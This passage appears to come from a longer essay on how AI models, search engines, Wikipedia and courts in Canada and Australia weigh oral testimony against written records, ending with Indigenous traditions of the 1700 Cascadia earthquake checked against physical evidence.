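Usher warns that officials who do not accept an elder's inferences are liable to dismiss the observations behind them as anecdotes, a discount very like the one in Harrow. Usher recommends recording the two separately, much as a scientific report separates results from conclusions. A user could do the same in a prompt by giving a model the elder's sightings of a river separately from the elder's account of why it rose, though Guan did not try this.

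Some of Guan's other claims about Harrow are closer to a land dispute than the fever is, such as that the ford was deeper before the bridge was built, that villagers cut the east-bank ditches after the great flood, and that the upper fields flood more often now than two generations ago. When no method was stated, the five models that extended Oren's record to natural causes also extended it to these claims, by 12.8 to 25.1 points, but Llama did not. Guan never combined these claims with the river spirit, so nobody knows whether Oren's belief would also make the models trust him less about where people used to cross the river.

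Oren and Teo are also both villagers, so the experiment doesn't test how models weigh a villager's word against a land office's. The models know that Oren is reliable only because Harrow keeps a written log. Few elders have a log like this, so a model judging a real boundary would usually have no record of accuracy to extrapolate from, and might instead rank sources by type, as Schuster and colleagues found.

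## What AI search engines cite, and Wikipedia's rule on published sources

An AI search engine, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT with web search turned on, looks for its own sources. Schuster and colleagues gave their models both accounts of Sarah Kim's birthday, but a search engine may never find an elder's account, and then the model has nothing to weigh against the land register. Several teams have counted which websites these systems cite, and their audits do not show AI search favouring government sites more than ordinary search does. It more strongly favours published reference works, above all Wikipedia, which has its own rule against unpublished sources.

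### How an answer gets its sources

Before anyone asks a question, a search company's crawler follows links and copies the pages it reaches into an index. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the later steps in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. The system rewrites the user's question as search terms, a search engine retrieves candidate pages, and a ranking program scores them for relevance and credibility. A language model then writes an answer from the selected passages and attaches citations.

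Search engines can't find unpublished knowledge because they index only material that is online. A search engine could find the Rumah Jeffery villagers' account of their history only because outside researchers interviewed them and put the results online. A community's own web page can be indexed and still rank too low to be included in the results given to the model.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions to four AI search engines and found no citations in 8.8 per cent of the responses. In those cases the model probably answered from its training data, which has gaps in its coverage of oral knowledge.

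A cited page may contribute nothing to the answer. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese platforms that mark citations inside the answer and found that nearly 40 per cent of the listed sources never appeared in the answer's text. An audit that only counts links can therefore miss much of what shapes an answer.

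### Government pages and reference works

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made the most useful comparison in *Answer Bubbles* because they included ordinary Google search. They took 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, and put them to Google search and two AI systems. These were Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, and what they call Search GPT, which is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a web search tool. They later added Perplexity's search, with a Grok model writing the answers.

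| System | Links per question | Government and institutional (%) | Encyclopaedias and reference (%) | Social media and forums (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google search | 9.3 | 7.9 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Google AI Overviews | 4.0 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Search GPT | 3.2 | 7.0 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity with Grok | 5.7 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 0.0 |

AI search and ordinary search gave government and institutional sites about the same share of links, between 7 and 9.1 per cent in every system. Because the AI systems cite fewer pages, they showed fewer of these links in total. Multiplying the share by the number of links gives about 73 per 100 questions for ordinary Google and about 22 for Search GPT.

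Reference works make up a large share of Search GPT's citations because it cites few sources of other kinds. It cited about 87 reference works per 100 questions, while ordinary Google listed about 102 in lists three times as long. Search GPT mostly left out the forums, shops and small sites that fill the rest of a Google page, so its readers would almost never come across a villager's Facebook post, as someone scrolling through Google results might.

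Huang and colleagues also measured how much each cited page contributed. For 1,100 questions per system, they split the answers into single factual statements and had another model estimate whether any passage in a cited page supported each statement. They then compared each page with the average for pages cited in the same answer. Government pages were 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points below that average, and encyclopaedias were 2.2 to 8.8 points above it. In Google's AI Overviews, social media and forum pages were 22.1 points below it.

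Encyclopaedias' advantage may come partly from the scoring method. It scores a page by its best-matching passage, so long pages, including many Wikipedia articles, have more chances to match. When the researchers averaged over all the passages instead, the apparent penalty for short pages almost disappeared. The figures also don't measure whether a page deserved more space than it got.

Tentative words, such as "perhaps", were 40 per cent less frequent in Search GPT's answers than in those of the same model without search, and 60 per cent less frequent in AI Overviews. Words of certainty were also less frequent, but by a smaller margin. This could matter for testimony, since "residents say that their grandparents farmed here" means something different from "residents' grandparents farmed here". But the study did not compare the answers' wording with that of the cited pages, so it does not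 show that the systems remove such qualifications.

The questions date from around 2018, GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, and all the Google searches ran from one town in Illinois. Many of the questions were about songs, films and sports, on which governments have no official position. A set of questions about disputed land might give quite different shares.

### How the question set changes the total

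Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, from May 2026, seems at first to show a much stronger preference for government sources. They collected 26,266 different pages cited by the public web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Government sites received 33 per cent of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites, they report.

This total depends on what counts as government. The largest "government" site is PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's archive of biomedical research papers. The list also includes PubMed, the institutes' index of such papers. A university team's paper is not an official record just because a government site hosts it. Without these two sites, the government share of citations to the top 25 falls to about 17.5 per cent.

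The top 25 sites also received less than a quarter of all citations. The government sites among them received about 7.9 per cent of all citations, or 4.2 per cent without the two research services. The total government share must be somewhat higher, because smaller agencies fall outside the top 25, but these figures don't suggest that a third of AI search citations go to government sites.

The choice of questions also raised the total. The audit covered only politics, health and the environment, and excluded questions mainly about countries other than the United States. The political questions dealt largely with President Trump's administration, which helps explain the 304 citations of the White House's website. The environmental questions came from users of a chatbot built on scientific reports about climate and biodiversity, and the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and a federal climate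 site were all on the list. The audit did not include a comparison with ordinary search, which might have returned just as many official pages.

In China, Zhen and colleagues put 614 questions to the web and app versions of four platforms, three times each, and analysed 160,860 citations. Government institutions received 4.5 per cent of the citations and encyclopaedias 5.7 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for news media and 24.1 per cent for specialist industry sites. Zhen and colleagues work for a company that monitors AI search, and they designed the questions to study how brands appear in answers, so the low government share is unsurprising.

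The government share rose to 14.7 per cent for questions about law. It was 8.2 per cent for healthcare and between 1 and 4 per cent for most consumer subjects. Much of this variation is reasonable. For example, one question asked how to apply for public rental housing in Zhengzhou, where the city government sets the application procedure.

The Chinese figure also leaves out the scripted newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues traced, because Zhen and colleagues count newspapers as news media. The state's wording may therefore appear in more answers than the 4.5 per cent suggests.

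Other audits found different preferences. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations from real users' conversations and found that 9 per cent went to news outlets. Yang also describes a 2024 audit of three systems on 48 questions of public interest. The systems mostly cited American commercial and news sites, and rarely cited government or academic material. Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten platforms and found that some favour their own companies' sites. On ByteDance's Doubao, ByteDance sites received 25.9 per cent of the citations, 13.5 times their share on other platforms.

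A source does not need official status to be cited often by these systems. Liu and colleagues checked the 20 most-cited sites on each platform and found that ordinary users could publish on an average of 12.7 of them. A source does not need a human author either. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detection program on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect, and it classified about 16 per cent as AI-generated. But these systems cannot cite an eyewitness who has never published anything.

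The audits suggest it is less likely that AI search systematically replaces ordinary websites with government pages, which would be one form of legibility bias. They do not test for legibility bias itself, because they do not check which sources were right.

### PageRank as a measure of authority

The ranking step could still disadvantage a community whose knowledge is online. Google's founders developed PageRank in the 1990s to estimate a page's importance from the links that point to it. One can picture a reader who usually clicks on a random link but sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's score is the share of time that this reader spends on it:

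score = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × the sum, over every page linking to it, of (that page's score ÷ its number of outgoing links)

Here N is the number of pages, and d is the chance that the reader follows a link, usually set at 0.85. In an invented web of 1,000 pages, the average score is 0.001. A village association's page with no incoming links scores 0.15 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00015, whatever it contains. If a newspaper's page with a score of 0.01 then makes the association's page one of its ten outgoing links, that link adds 0.85 × 0.01 ÷ 10, or 0.00085. This raises the association's page to the average score without anyone checking its facts about the village.

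*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise authoritative sources, using PageRank as the measure of authority. It gave five fairly small Qwen and Llama models lists of web domains, drawn from a set of 10,000, and compared the models' ratings with the domains' PageRank scores on a scale from 0 to 9. The best rank correlation was about 0.75, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Showing the models text from the sites usually reduced agreement, so they seem to have relied mainly on recognising the sites' names.

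For people and works, the benchmark measures authority by the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on them. Yao and colleagues applied this measure only to basketball players, films and songs, whose fame is at least easy to count. As a general measure, it would not work for places like Rumah Jeffery, because the scale is logarithmic and something with no Wikipedia article has no position on it.

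However, there is good evidence that considering a source's authority can help. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D can prevent heart disease and cancer. For each question, they collected ten web pages from a mix of sites with high and low PageRank. A model rated the ten web addresses for authority without seeing the pages' contents, then answered using only the top one, three or five pages.

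Without a filter, the five models answered between 50.8 and 58.3 per cent of the questions correctly, little better than chance. The authority filter raised the range to between 63.3 and 76.7 per cent, and every model improved at every setting, by about 6 to 18 points. Choosing pages by relevance instead lowered the scores of four of the five models, presumably because a health blog can be relevant to a question and still be misleading.

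The gain came from the models' own ratings of the addresses, not from PageRank, so it is not evidence that counting links improves accuracy. It also came from subjects that hospitals and scientific bodies have usually examined, and from a set of pages that the researchers had stocked with weak sources. The same filter would help with a land dispute only if well-known sites were also more accurate about who had farmed there. If the community's page ranked sixth of the ten, the filter would remove it at all three settings, and the model would receive no sign that anybody disagreed.

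The models' ratings favour government sources, although the citation counts do not. Government domains in the benchmark had an average PageRank of 5.7, but four models for which Yao and colleagues report this comparison gave them average scores between about 8 and 9. The education department of Xinjiang, in western China, had a PageRank of 2, and one model gave it 9. Yao and colleagues consider the higher scores accurate, because only official bodies can register government domains and a local office may attract few links.

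PageRank can indeed underrate the office that makes a decision. But a restricted web address proves only who published a page. The Xinjiang department's site is the best source for its own rules but could be a poor one for what happens in the region's schools. Some of the models' tendency to rate sites above their PageRank was also not specific to governments, since they did the same for most social media sites when given only the name.

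A small official site therefore has an advantage over a small community site. Both may have few incoming links, but the official address signals to the model that an institution stands behind the page. Yao and colleagues did not test whether models also recognise an Indigenous association or a village council. They acknowledge that a specialist's little-known blog can be more authoritative on its subject than a popular news site. An elder's page about a boundary could be a similar case.

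### Wikipedia's published-source rule

Wikipedia was the most-cited site in all four systems that Huang and colleagues compared and in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit. Search GPT cited it for 49 per cent of questions. Material that Wikipedia's editors exclude is therefore less likely to reach an AI answer, even if the AI company made no decision about it.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check what an article says against a reliable published source. A companion policy forbids original research, so editors may not add facts from their own observations or interviews. For example, a brewer who knows a recipe from long practice cannot cite that practice as a source. Editors mark unsupported statements "citation needed" and can remove them.

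In 2011 Achal Prabhala, a writer in Bangalore and an adviser to the Wikimedia Foundation, tried to find a way for Wikipedia articles to cite speech. The foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, paid for the Oral Citations Project, which interviewed people in India and South Africa so that editors could cite the recordings much as they cite books. Priya Sen directed a documentary about the project, and Zen Marie filmed the South African part, according to the Centre for Internet & Society's *People are Knowledge*. *Wiki goes the oral citation way* (Chokkapan S, 2012) gives the example of women in Limpopo, South Africa's northernmost province, who are expert at brewing beer from the fruit of the marula tree.

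Prabhala's case rests partly on who gets to publish. The verifiability policy is based on the assumption that anything worth including will have appeared in print somewhere. *Oral Citations on Hindi Wikipedia* quotes a reply from the *Signpost*, Wikipedia's newspaper: Britain publishes a book a year for every 372 citizens, whereas people in India and South Africa rarely write local information down. On that view, the lack of a printed source for marula brewing reflects the publishing industry and is weak evidence that the brewing is unimportant or the description wrong.

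Chimurenga Chronicle's *Where People are Knowledge* reports another argument, that many books are based on interviews. If an anthropologist records the brewers and a university press publishes the result, Wikipedia can cite it. If a Wikipedia editor records the same women saying the same things, Wikipedia generally can't cite the recording. The recording may even be better evidence, since listeners hear the brewers' own words rather than an anthropologist's selection from them.

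The project conceded that the rule has a practical purpose. No Tech Magazine's *People Are Knowledge* (2012) quotes it as acknowledging the time and care that go into printed works and saying that restricting sources "makes the enterprise workable". Wikipedia's editors are mostly strangers to one another and often anonymous. They can agree on whether a book contains a sentence without agreeing on whether its author is honest. If they cited their own interviews, they would also have to decide whom to record, whether the speaker was in a position to know, and what to do when another household gave a different account.

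A recording solves part of this problem because it lets anybody check that the brewer said what the article reports. A page reference does no more than this for a book. But a recording lacks a publisher's selection and checking, which vary a great deal between publishers. This lack matters little for a recipe that many brewers can confirm and nobody has a reason to invent. It matters much more for a disputed boundary, where each side could upload recordings of twenty relatives who agree with it, and an article might then favour whichever side recorded more people.

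Prabhala presented the film in Haifa, Israel, in 2011. *When Knowledge Isn't Written, Does It Still Count?* (2011) described it as perhaps the sharpest criticism of Wikipedia's approach, at a time when some critics wanted to rethink the whole Western tradition of footnotes. English Wikipedia's editors still kept both policies. Wikimedia volunteers have remained interested in the idea, but a later page on the experimental wiki Wikispore, *Getting to work on Oral Citations / Oral Knowledge*, lists the work's stage as "Brainstorming / Exploring".

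English Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources allows audio and video, including recorded speech, if a reputable organisation has broadcast, distributed or archived it. A film of the Wororra lawman Sam Woolagoodja in a national archive could support a statement in an article, and an AI search engine could then repeat that statement. If a Wororra family recorded the same story at home and uploaded it themselves, editors would probably reject it, even if the speaker knew the country well.

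## How courts in Canada and Australia weigh oral history

Wikipedia's editors can leave out a claim that has no published source, but a judge in a land case has to reach a decision and give reasons, even when the events predate written records in the area. Since the 1990s, judges in Canada and Australia have explained at length how much weight to give oral history against a settler's memoir or a government document, and they have often disagreed.

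Indigenous peoples in Canada and Australia can hold land rights that predate the colonial state. To prove Aboriginal title in Canada, a group must show that it exclusively occupied the land when Britain asserted sovereignty (1846 in British Columbia). To prove native title in Australia, claimants must show that their rights come from laws and customs their society has observed since Britain asserted sovereignty there (1788 in the south-east). In both countries, the judge asks whether the claim is more likely than not to be true.

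### The hearsay rule

Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered in court as proof of what it asserts. Common-law courts traditionally exclude it because the person who made the statement was not under oath and cannot be cross-examined. Alexi's *The main concern of the hearsay rule* quotes a Canadian judgment that gives the example of an engineer called to explain why a bridge collapsed. The engineer may repeat what the bridge tender said, but this does not prove that the tender was right.

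An elder who describes picking berries on a hillside as a child is giving oral testimony, and the opposing lawyer can ask what year it was and who else was there. If the elder adds that the hillside belonged to a great-grandmother's family, that claim may come from someone long dead. Oral tradition is by definition passed down after the original witnesses have died, so a strict hearsay rule would exclude most of it.

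Many documents, like oral histories, come from people who have died and can't be cross-examined. But the common law has long made exceptions to the hearsay rule for public records and certain old documents, partly because officials have a duty to record things accurately. It also has an exception for what dead people said about public or general rights. Canadian judges can admit other hearsay if it is necessary and reliable enough. In *R. v. Khelawon* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada applied this approach to statements by complainants who had died before the trial.

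A judge who admits an oral history as evidence must still decide how much weight to give it, and may decide not to believe it.

### Delgamuukw and the "equal footing"

The hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en peoples claimed 58,000 square kilometres of north-western British Columbia, in a trial with 318 days of testimony. They relied on two formal kinds of oral history. A Gitksan *adaawk* is a House's account of its ancestors, laws and territory, and a Wet'suwet'en *kungax* is a song, dance or performance that ties its holders to their land. People perform both at feasts, where anyone can dispute a detail.

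In 1991 the trial judge, Allan McEachern, admitted these histories because there was no other way to prove the peoples' past, but he allowed them only to confirm other evidence that people had lived in the territory early on. He limited their use because, in his view, they were not literally true, mixed fact with belief and included mythology. He also found that the group that checked them was too small for its agreement to count as a general reputation, and that the histories had too little detail about particular pieces of land.

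McEachern also heard family recollections. He accepted that they proved land use for about the past hundred years, but found that they did not go back far enough. The chiefs had filed sworn statements of each House's boundaries, based largely on what dead relatives had said. McEachern called these the best evidence available on internal boundaries, but refused to admit the relatives' accounts. His reasons were that neighbouring peoples did not know of them, the boundaries were in dispute, and the communities had been discussing land claims for years, which cast doubt on their objectivity.

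In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), Chief Justice Antonio Lamer replied that McEachern's objections to the *adaawk* and *kungax* applied more or less to all oral histories, so if they were enough to deny these histories independent weight, no oral history could have any. Lamer held that courts must put oral histories "on an equal footing" with the historical documents judges are used to.

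A judge who lets oral history only confirm other evidence can reject a claim that the evidence as a whole supports. In an invented example, a judge starts from even odds that a House used a certain valley in 1846. The surviving documents do not mention the House, which is slight evidence against the claim (a likelihood ratio of 0.9). The House's oral history is three times as likely if the House used the valley as if it did not. If the two kinds of evidence err independently, the probability that the House used the valley is about 73 per cent, and the House should win on this point. A judge who gives the oral history no independent weight reaches only 47 per cent, and the House loses.

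Lamer also rejected the reasons for excluding the boundary statements. Land claims that reach a court are always in dispute, and these communities had been discussing theirs for so long because the province had refused to recognise Aboriginal title. An oral history becomes an established reputation only if people keep talking about it, but under the trial judge's 1991 approach, talking about it too much or too close to the trial made it suspect.

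Putting oral histories on an equal footing did not require judges to believe all of them. Lamer acknowledged that oral histories express a people's values as well as recording its past, which makes them harder to use as evidence of what happened. The judgment quotes a royal commission's finding that people may also repeat such accounts to support a family's claim to authority and prestige. That is a good reason for caution when an account supports the teller's family's claim to land. Lamer also let many of McEachern's other findings stand, including the rejection of two anthropologists' expert evidence.

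The Supreme Court did not decide whether the peoples held title. It ordered a new trial, partly because the chiefs had changed their claim from separate House territories to two national ones without formally amending it. The Centre for First Nations Governance's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* notes that the new trial never took place. Therefore, no court has reweighed the histories in that case under Lamer's rule.

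### How reliable is the witness?

In 2001, the Supreme Court of Canada limited the rule in *Mitchell v. Minister of National Revenue*. Michael Mitchell, a Mohawk grand chief from Akwesasne, had brought goods across the St Lawrence River from the United States in 1988 and refused to pay duty on them. He claimed an Aboriginal right to bring goods across the river for trade.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin held that oral history is admissible if it is useful and reasonably reliable. Alexi's *Oral history and the Court of Appeal in Mitchell v. M.N.R* summarises two ways it can be useful. It may provide evidence of ancestral practices that is not available elsewhere, or it may show how the people themselves understand the right they claim. Reliability depends on whether the witness is a reasonably reliable source of that people's history. According to the passage quoted in Alexi's *The second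 dimension of reliability in aboriginal cases*, a judge need not find any special guarantee of reliability, but may ask how well the witness can know and recount the traditions. The answers can affect whether the judge admits the evidence and how much weight the judge gives it.

McLachlin also warned judges not to give such evidence more weight than it can reasonably bear. Equal treatment keeps courts from ignoring a claimant's good evidence, but it does not strengthen weak evidence. Mitchell lost because there was very little evidence that the Mohawks had traditionally carried trade goods north across the river, as their trade had run mainly east and west.

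In the Tsilhqot'in case, the judge set out a procedure for assessing the reliability of oral history. The Tsilhqot'in claimed title to part of their territory in central British Columbia, and Justice David Vickers heard the case over 339 days. In a 2004 ruling, before most of the elders testified, Vickers asked the lawyers to establish certain facts before a witness told a story: who had told it to the witness, how the two were related, what reputation the earlier teller had, and whether that person had seen the event or only heard of it. He also wanted to know how the community preserved its histories, who was entitled to tell them, and what the community did to keep them accurate.

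These questions concern each person who passed an oral history on, so the other side can challenge the account at any step. They resemble the Hawaiian teachers' question about who had taught a source. In the 2007 judgment, Vickers compared the elders' accounts with documents and with the evidence of historians, anthropologists and other experts, and criticised the disrespect for Aboriginal people in many of the historical documents. But Vickers refused to dismiss an oral tradition merely because no outside source confirmed it, since that would bring back the rule Lamer had rejected.

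Vickers concluded that the Tsilhqot'in had proved title to a large part of the area, but did not declare it, because of the way they had framed their claim. In 2014 the Supreme Court declared title, the first time a Canadian court had declared Aboriginal title. By then the main legal dispute was how intensively a semi-nomadic people had to use land to occupy it. The Supreme Court relied on Vickers' findings of fact and accepted that regular use of a territory for hunting and fishing could be enough.

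### Cowichan: an old village in a modern suburb

The land in the Cowichan case lies in Richmond, a city in Metro Vancouver. The Cowichan Nation, whose main communities are on Vancouver Island, sought title to Tl'uqtinus, a summer village site on the Fraser River, and a right to fish in the river's south arm. According to Seaman's *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area*, it was the first Aboriginal title claim a court had decided in an urban setting. The trial took 513 days, probably a Canadian record, and the August 2025 judgment is 863 pages long.

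The Cowichan had to prove that they occupied a place where they lived for only part of each year. The law firm BLG (2025) writes that they supported this with oral history, ethnographic studies, archaeology and documents. Mondaq's *Aboriginal title affirmed in Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* adds that the record included thousands of historical documents. Because the court had all this evidence, the result does not show whether oral history alone would have been enough.

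Justice Barbara Young found that the Cowichan held Aboriginal title to part of the area they had claimed, including some of the riverbed, and had a right to fish the south arm for food. She also declared some land titles held by the federal government and the city invalid, but suspended that order for 18 months. The Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel private owners' titles, and BLG expects that appeal courts or negotiations will have to settle how those titles fit with Aboriginal title.

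The Musqueam Indian Band and the Tsawwassen First Nation contested the claim, as did the governments and the port authority. Because Indigenous peoples were on both sides, a rule that always favoured Indigenous accounts over official ones could not have settled the dispute.

Another objection came from Montrose Properties, the largest landowner in the area, with about 120 hectares of industrial land. It argued after the judgment that it should have been part of the case (Gupta, 2026, *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long to challenge Cowichan title*). In June 2026 Young refused to reopen the trial and called the attempt an abuse of process (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*). Montrose's complaint was about fairness to landowners, and even if it were justified, it would not make the Cowichan's history less accurate.

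British Columbia is appealing the judgment, according to Mondaq's *Cowichan Tribes court affirms flexible approach to Aboriginal right to fish*. The Supreme Court of Canada may meanwhile change the law in a separate case. In October 2026, The Canadian Press reported that the court had agreed that month to hear the Nuchatlaht First Nation's claim to about 200 square kilometres of Nootka Island.

### Yorta Yorta: a settler's books against living witnesses

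The Yorta Yorta people claimed public land and waters along the Murray and Goulburn rivers in south-eastern Australia. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v The State of Victoria* (1998), Justice Howard Olney found that they had no native title. He had sat for 114 days and heard 201 witnesses, many of them in or near the claim area. The Native Title Act at that time freed the court from the rules of evidence, so the hearsay rule did not exclude the oral accounts, and the dispute was about how much weight to give them.

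Olney found many senior claimants credible. Their knowledge of their family trees was "most impressive" and, with minor exceptions, accurate. Some official papers were less reliable. One ancestor, Annabella Howard, was 23 according to a marriage certificate of 1873, which puts her birth in about 1850, but 99 according to a death certificate of 1936, which puts it in about 1837.

Cross-examination also exposed weaknesses in the oral evidence. Olney found that two senior claimants had lied about a minor matter, and that several younger witnesses had embellished what they had learned. One man described a rock as a men's ceremonial ground that was closed to women, but the evidence showed only that he and another elder had decided this in about 1989. Another elder, whom Olney considered thoroughly honest, said under cross-examination that he knew of secret men's sites but did not reveal where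 they were. Olney drew no conclusion from this.

Olney's preferred source on the customs of earlier generations was the books of Edward Curr, a settler who had grazed sheep in the area from 1841 to 1851. Curr had seen Aboriginal society before it broke down and had got on fairly well with the people there. The claimants knew of that period only through traditions, which Olney gave less weight because, by his count, they had been passed down over more than two hundred years.

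There is a reasonable argument for this, since Curr was an eyewitness and died long before anybody could claim native title. But he was not neutral, because his sheep grazed on the land of the people he described. He published the books in 1883 and 1886, more than thirty years after he left, so the court was comparing one man's written memories with memories that a community had passed on by speech.

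Several claimants said that, by tradition, they took only as much food as they needed. Curr had written that the people he knew ate everything they had with no thought for the next day, like "the beasts of the forest", and left small fish to die beside the water. Olney concluded that conserving food was not a traditional custom. Yet both accounts could be accurate. People may have been careless with fish in the 1840s, when there were plenty, and their grandchildren may have learned restraint after settlers had cleared the land and dammed the rivers. The court would then have to decide how far a custom can change and still count as traditional, which is a question of law rather than of which witness to believe.

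Olney's decisive finding was that the claimants' ancestors had stopped observing their traditional laws before the end of the nineteenth century. He relied partly on the lack of evidence that they had continued, and partly on an 1881 petition in which 42 Aboriginal men asked the governor of New South Wales for farmland. They wrote that settlers and the government had taken all their land, and that their "old mode of life" no longer suited what they had been taught. The claimants' own lawyers had submitted the petition to show how long the claimants' people had been trying to recover land, but Olney read it as an admission that the old customs had ended.

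Daniel Matthews, the missionary who ran the settlement where many of the signatories lived, almost certainly helped to write the petition. He also suppressed Aboriginal languages and customs there, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Submissions* to the later appeal. People asking a governor for farmland had good reason to present themselves as ready to give up their old ways, whether or not they had. If a missionary punished or discouraged a custom, the lack of records of it is weak evidence that people had stopped practising it.

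### Critics and appeals

Curr's reliability is disputed. Harris (2003) cites the historian Diane Barwick, who wrote that during an 1877 royal commission people mocked Curr's ignorance of Aboriginal people, and that later writers quoted him without knowing his views were false. State Library Victoria's *Edward Curr & Native Title* describes Curr as a reputable source, but says that the court's reading of him had problems and that settlers often misunderstood what they saw. On this view, the court could have accepted Curr's observations but needed to be more careful about what it inferred from them.

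The Yorta Yorta claimants lost their first appeal, *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v State of Victoria* (2001), by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia. Chief Justice Michael Black dissented and explained why colonial writings need the same scrutiny as oral accounts. He reasoned that a casual observer may see little of another culture because people choose not to reveal it, or because the observer comes at the wrong time or does not know what to look for. A written statement can also gain authority through repetition without becoming better supported.

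Black accepted that written evidence may be a very good guide to a single event, such as whether a ship sank with everyone on board, but thought it a poorer guide to how a people's customs changed over decades. Curr had described about ten years of that process. Black also pointed to evidence that customs had continued during the period for which Olney thought the record contained no such evidence. Matthews' diaries describe people at the mission still gathering traditional food, and in an 1899 paper he wrote about some traditional practices in the present tense. On the petition, Black noted that giving up an old way of life does not necessarily mean giving up the laws that go with it.

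In *Members of the Yorta Yorta Aboriginal Community v Victoria* (2002), the High Court of Australia voted five to two to dismiss a further appeal. The leading judgment says it would have been wrong to assume that written evidence is inherently better than oral testimony, but finds that Olney, the trial judge, had not done so. The claimants had themselves relied heavily on Curr and had not challenged the petition's accuracy at trial. Weighing the evidence was a task for the judge who had heard it.

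The ruling is weaker support for documents than it may appear. The High Court decided only that Olney had been entitled to rely on Curr, not that Curr was right about the fish. It also accepted that customs can change, and required observance to be only "substantially" uninterrupted, partly because continuity is so hard to prove from oral traditions. But under the court's test, it does not matter why a society stopped observing its laws. Monica Morgan, a Yorta Yorta spokeswoman, had already objected that Olney's test punished her people for what colonisation had done to them, according to a 1999 report in the Koori History Newspaper Archive. Her objection is to the legal test, so it would stand even if every fact in the judgment were correct.

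### Questions for witnesses and documents

The courts gave different weight to oral history, but their judges asked similar questions about it. Black's dissent shows that most of these questions apply equally to documents.

| Question | Oral history | Document |
|---|---|---|
| How did the source come to know? | Tsilhqot'in elders named the people who had taught them | Curr lived in the area for ten years but published decades later |
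| Who could have corrected it? | Guests at a Gitksan feast can object to a detail | Some of Curr's contemporaries thought him ignorant |
| What was it for? | An account may support a family's standing | The 1881 petition asked for farmland |
| Does it answer the question at issue? | The *adaawk* gave little detail about particular land, in the trial judge's view | Curr described the 1840s, not the following decades |
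| Does independent evidence agree? | Archaeology and documents supported the Cowichan | Matthews' diaries cast doubt on one reading of the petition |

None of these questions sets a fixed weight for either kind of source. Vickers and Olney both asked how the old traditions had reached the witnesses, but they came to very different views of the traditions' value. The questions are most useful for finding specific weaknesses, such as a sacred-site rule that two men made in 1989.

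Judges can also question witnesses directly, and opposing lawyers have an incentive to look for mistakes. A language model could ask its user who taught an elder or whether anyone from the land office had visited a site, but it could not watch the elder answer. Courts can also spend hundreds of days on a single claim, and appeal judges usually let the judge who heard the testimony decide how much weight to give it.

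A court's decision is also narrower than a finding about history. Claimants have to prove their case, so they can lose for lack of evidence even if their account is true. The law also determines which facts matter. Proof that a people occupied a valley exclusively in 1846 might establish title in British Columbia, whereas an Australian court would also ask whether they had kept observing their laws ever since. Some statutes elsewhere list spoken testimony as an accepted form of proof, which leaves less to the judge's discretion.

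These judgments therefore don't show how often oral history or documents are wrong. Olney preferred Curr's account and Vickers trusted the elders, but neither judge had an independent record of what had happened to check his choice against. Physical evidence can provide such a record for some traditions, those about events that left marks in the ground.

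## Oral traditions checked against physical evidence

Indigenous peoples on the coast of Washington and Oregon have stories of a great earthquake and flood. Researchers can check these stories against groups of dead cedars in the region's tidal estuaries, without relying on storytellers or settlers' memoirs. Salt water killed the trees when the ground beneath them suddenly dropped.

### An earthquake on a January night

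The Cascadia subduction zone is a fault about 80 km offshore, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. It runs from Vancouver Island to northern California. Scientists at first assumed it could not produce a very large earthquake, because it had been quiet since Europeans settled the coast. They changed their minds because of the drowned cedars, which finished their growth for 1699 and died between September 1699 and May 1700, as Jefferson Public Radio (2022) reports. Japanese records describe a tsunami that arrived without any report of shaking, and working back from its arrival puts the earthquake at about 9 pm on 26 January 1700.

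Ludwin, Dennis and colleagues (2005), in *Dating the 1700 Cascadia Earthquake*, compared that date with 40 stories of shaking or flooding from along the coast. Nine of the stories contained enough information to estimate a date. In 1930, for example, a man named La'bid said that his account of an earthquake that brought down every Kwakiutl house was "seven generations old". The researchers assumed that a generation lasts between 15 and 40 years:

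earliest date = 1930 − (7 × 40) = 1650

latest date = 1930 − (7 × 15) = 1825

All nine ranges include the years 1690 to 1715. Their midpoints average 1690, or 1701 without the earliest and latest. The 1701 figure is less precise than it looks, because the ranges average about 176 years wide and their midpoints run from about 1558 to 1748. Eight of the nine ranges also include 1730, when a tsunami from South America reached Japan. Four of the nine stories mention flooding but no shaking, and Ludwin and colleagues accept that a distant earthquake could have caused those floods.

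The details in these accounts are better evidence than the dates. In 1964 Chief Louis Nookmis, aged 84, described how the land shook at night and a big wave then destroyed the people of Pachena Bay, on Vancouver Island, while a community living on high ground survived. A rupture of the nearby fault would produce a strong earthquake followed by a wave, whereas a tsunami from South America would not have shaken the ground. The timing at night also agrees with the Japanese records, though a guess would be right about half the time. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *1700 Cascadia Subduction Zone Earthquake* summarises other elders' accounts, which describe shaking so violent that people could not stand.

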